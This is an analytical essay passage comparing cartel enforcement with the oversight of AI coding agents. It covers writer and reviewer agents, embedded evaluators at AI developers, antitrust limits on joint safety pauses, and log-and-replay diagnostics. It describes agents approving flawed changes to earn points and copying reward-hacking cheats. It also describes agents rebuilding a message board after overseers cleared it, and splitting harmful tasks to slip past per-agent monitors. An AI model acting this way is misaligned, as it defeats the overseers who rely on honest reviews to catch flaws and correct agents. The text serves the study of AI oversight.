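Immunity for the first to confess, secret price cuts and rankings that favour cheap sellers all rely on one seller gaining at the others' expense. That works because each seller has its own owner and profit. But the agents that write and review code belong to the same company, which normally gives them the same goal of producing working software. A reviewer therefore doesn't gain at the writer's expense when it rejects a flawed change.

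If either agent gains anything from a bad approval, it's usually because of how the company measures their work. Suppose a reviewer earns one point for each approval and loses ten if someone later finds a flaw in the change. If the change is flawed with probability p, and people eventually notice a share s of flaws, approving it pays whenever

10 × p × s < 1

If every flaw is discovered, a reviewer maximizing its points should reject any change that is more than 10 per cent likely to be flawed. If only one flaw in four is discovered, it should approve changes that are up to 40 per cent likely to be flawed. A calibrated-regret audit based on these points would fault the careful reviewers, just as it would fault the honest agents in Vaid's experiments.

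Unlike a competition authority, which can't decide what sellers earn, the company can stop awarding points for approvals, or take them back when a flaw turns up a year later. It can therefore use any remedy that works through incentives, provided incentives are causing the problem.

### When no one gains by leaving the group

A cartel should fall apart once holding its price is no longer profitable. Coordination among agents may continue even when it is no longer rewarded, depending on which of the three causes is at work. Reviewers that approve bad changes to earn points should stop once those approvals no longer earn any. Reviewers that copy earlier approvals may continue, just as many of Vaid's programming agents copied cheats that earned them nothing.

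Shared training is even harder to overcome with rewards. In the earlier example, about 15 per cent of tasks had a mistake that went undetected when the reviewer was a copy of the writer. Those reviewers missed the mistakes rather than concealing them, so they would have had nothing to report in return for a bonus. A bonus might make them check more carefully, but that would help only with flaws they are able to detect.

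Shared aims can sustain coordination even among agents that understand exactly what is going on. Suppose each seller in the four-seller market cares about the group's total profit instead of its own. At a price of 2.05, the four earn 0.804 a round between them. If one undercuts to 1.61, it earns 0.355 and the others about 0.104 each, so the total falls to 0.667. The undercutter gains 0.154, but the other three lose 0.291 between them. A seller that wants a high total therefore wouldn't undercut, even if the market opened for only one round and nobody could punish it.

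The patience condition doesn't apply here, because these sellers weren't keeping the price up out of fear of retaliation. Slower detection, a ban on retaliation and a promise of immunity make undercutting safer, but that wouldn't give these sellers a reason to do it. A subsidy of more than 0.137 a round could still persuade a seller to undercut if the seller counted the subsidy as part of the group's profit. If the seller cared only about what customers paid the group, no subsidy would be large enough.

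Nobody has shown that reviewing agents share aims in this sense, but the teamwork training that OpenAI suspects contributed to the Hugging Face incident could make them more likely to. A reviewer trained this way might put the team's progress ahead of its own doubts. Anderson describes an alternative that rewards each agent for its own contribution. This avoids the problem but gives agents a reason to claim credit for others' work or hide their own. Such rivalry would make the agents more like the sellers that market remedies assume, including in their tendency to exploit one another.

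Taking away the means of coordination may not be enough either. According to Anderson, the agents in the Hugging Face incident rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared the original, so an overseer can't assume a disruption is permanent. The rebuilding is weaker evidence of shared aims than it may seem, because the board helped each agent with its own task.

### Which agent is responsible?

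Suppose one agent adds a function that is safe as long as another part of the program has checked its input. A week later, a second agent adds a page that passes unchecked input to that function. Each change looks harmless on its own, and a different reviewer approves each one. The flaw exists only in the combination, so neither approval is clearly wrong.

Anderson cites research in which monitoring each agent separately failed when someone had split a harmful task between several agents. He also cites a result that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it. Sanctions, leniency and outcome audits normally target one participant at a time. For problems like these, the overseer has to examine the whole sequence of changes.

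Blame matters less inside a company than between companies. A competition authority has to decide how much to fine each member of a cartel. A company that owns all its agents bears the loss whichever one was at fault, so it only needs to know what to change. But if the agent that writes and the agent that reviews come from different suppliers, assigning blame matters as much as it does in a cartel case, because each supplier will blame the other's agent.

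Another problem is deciding whether an updated agent is still the same agent. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", which differs by 1 per cent and has a clean record. In code review, this could happen without any bad intent. If a company suspends AI reviewers after ten bad approvals but restarts the count when it updates its model every two weeks, a reviewer that makes four bad approvals in each period will never reach the limit.

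A later suspension can't deter a copy of an agent that reviews a single change and then shuts down. Leniency for the first to confess also makes little sense for copies. If ten identical reviewers have approved the same flaw, which one confesses first is largely chance, and none has a separate future to protect by gaining immunity while the other nine are punished.

The company could instead keep a record for each combination of model version, prompt, memory and permissions, since these determine how the next copy behaves. After an update, it could carry over the old record until the new version passes the same tests. This makes sanctions more like a product recall than a punishment. A recall also reaches every copy at once, while a fine on one cartel member doesn't reach the others.

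Agents with different owners need an identity that outsiders can check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in networks of narrower agents rather than a single system. It proposes that such agents deal with one another in controlled virtual economies. Each agent would have a lasting, unforgeable identifier tied to a legally responsible owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its activity.

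Linking each agent's identifier to its owner is probably the most useful part of the proposal. An identifier can't settle whether Model A.1 is still Model A, but if the record followed the owner, a marketplace wouldn't need to know. It could then impose tighter limits on a sixth agent from an owner with five suspended ones. The proposal works less well against an owner that can set up new companies as easily as new agents. Activity logs also record only what two agents did, not whether they meant to coordinate.

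### Who would act as the competition authority?

In the code-review case, the company is the obvious candidate to oversee the agents, because it owns them, sees their logs and can switch them off. But it also benefits from fast approvals, and its customers may bear most of the harm if a flaw exposes their data. Three existing arrangements give outsiders access to a company's software or models. They differ in who can demand access and what happens if the outsider finds something wrong.

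RealPage has to open its code and training records to its monitor because a court approved the settlement, whereas the evaluators now working at AI developers are there by agreement with those companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators are involved and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

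METR's first reports show how much independence this allows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but says the models may plausibly have crossed their early-warning threshold by then. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside it, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know whether the findings rest on evidence they cannot see.

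OpenAI followed a month later with narrower projects. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access.

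Evaluators working inside a developer can catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Similarly, if an AI company's code-reviewing agents approve flawed changes to training software, the damage could reach the next model before anyone outside has a product to test. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI covers internal use of the models, where it could in principle look for such approvals.

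But the evaluators can only report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A developer could also decline to renew its agreement with them after an unwelcome report, whereas a seller under a court order can't dismiss its monitor for that reason.

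Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission may have less power over the early stages of development that embedded evaluators can observe.

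All of these arrangements focus on whoever supplies the software or the model. An ordinary company that buys agents and combines them into its own writing and reviewing team would usually have no outside overseer, even though the company's prompts, permissions and rewards largely determine how the team behaves. Its insurer or large customers could demand audits, much as lenders demand audited accounts. Any overseer at this scale would rely on AI to read the logs, and that AI might side with the agents it watches.

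### Competition law as an obstacle

METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors. In a market for flats or hotel rooms, competition authorities worry when a common supplier sees both rivals' secrets. Nothing suggests that METR passes information between the two companies, and Anthropic's redactions partly guard against that. But cartel law can still be an obstacle for developers that want to cooperate on safety through a common evaluator.

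Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem with a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it. The other developers would be told and would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

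- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each has a separate contract with a common auditor that triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If they sign a formal agreement, a court might treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright, without asking whether it was justified.

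Even a court that weighed the justification might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead concludes that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and consequences for defectors, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The patience condition implies the same, since a pause that requires a sacrifice from each participant holds the way a high price does, because partners can see a defection and respond to it.

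On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

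*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint, which cites no secret meeting and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, although it doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. If courts accept that reasoning, a developer takes a risk by asking whether cooperation is lawful.

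Politicians and officials are divided over whether to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

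Most of the competition experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the competition agencies, such as letters that assess a particular plan in advance. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

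That room should cover much of what developers need to tell each other about agents that collude. A developer that publishes test results showing that its model forms cartels reveals nothing about its prices or release dates. Developers would have to cooperate on a shared format for agent identifiers, but a standards body could draw it up. One of the Chamber's experts suggested using such a body for safety questions. An agreement among developers not to sell a certain kind of agent until it passes a test is far riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. The company with its own writing and reviewing agents can set rules for them without this problem, because it doesn't need to agree on them with a competitor.

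### Easier to inspect than a firm

AI agents are easier to control than cartels in several practical respects, although the comparison so far has mostly made them look harder to control. A company can log every message its agents send, every action they take and everything they read from or write to memory. An investigator who suspects that sellers met in a hotel has to rely on people's recollections and surviving documents. A company can also pause all its reviewer agents within seconds if something looks wrong, while no authority could close every petrol station in a region for an afternoon to investigate prices.

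The biggest advantage in overseeing AI agents is that a company can replay their decisions, whereas nobody can hold a cartel meeting again with one member missing. The company can restore the situation just before a bad approval, start 100 copies of the AI reviewer and see how many approve the same flawed change. It can then alter one thing at a time to see what affects the result.

| What the company changes | If far fewer copies approve, the likely cause is |
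|---|---|
| Removes the points for approvals | The reviewer was approving for gain |
| Removes earlier approvals from the record | The reviewer was copying |
| Removes the writer's name and messages | The reviewer was favouring or deferring to the writer |
| Uses a reviewing model from another family | The writer and reviewer shared a blind spot |

Such experiments address two of the obstacles. They help to separate coordination from correlation, and they can show which agent's behaviour has to change. The last comparison needs care, since a different model may catch more flaws because it is a better reviewer. A replay also can't always show how to divide the blame. If two reviewers approved a flawed change that either could have blocked, replacing either one prevents the failure, so both are responsible.

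Replay only works if the company has kept the exact model version, the prompt, the agent's notes and the state of any tools it used. If the agent was exchanging messages with other agents, the company has to restart those too, or feed the agent their recorded replies, which may stop making sense once it behaves differently. One run is weak evidence because a model can respond differently to the same input. A copy might also detect that it is in a replay and behave better than the original did.

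Because AI agents can be copied, the company can also test a new reviewer before release. It could run the new reviewer beside the old one for a month, without letting it approve anything, and compare their verdicts on the same changes. A firm can't test a new manager this way before hiring them. If the new reviewer proves too lenient, the company can fix the fault once and install the corrected version everywhere.

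These advantages are available only to whoever controls the agents. A company that runs both sides of a review can log, pause and replay them. In a market, each seller holds only its own agent's logs and prompt, and has little reason to share them voluntarily with a rival or an authority. An outside investigator could replay the whole market only if the law required every seller to keep these records and produce them on request.
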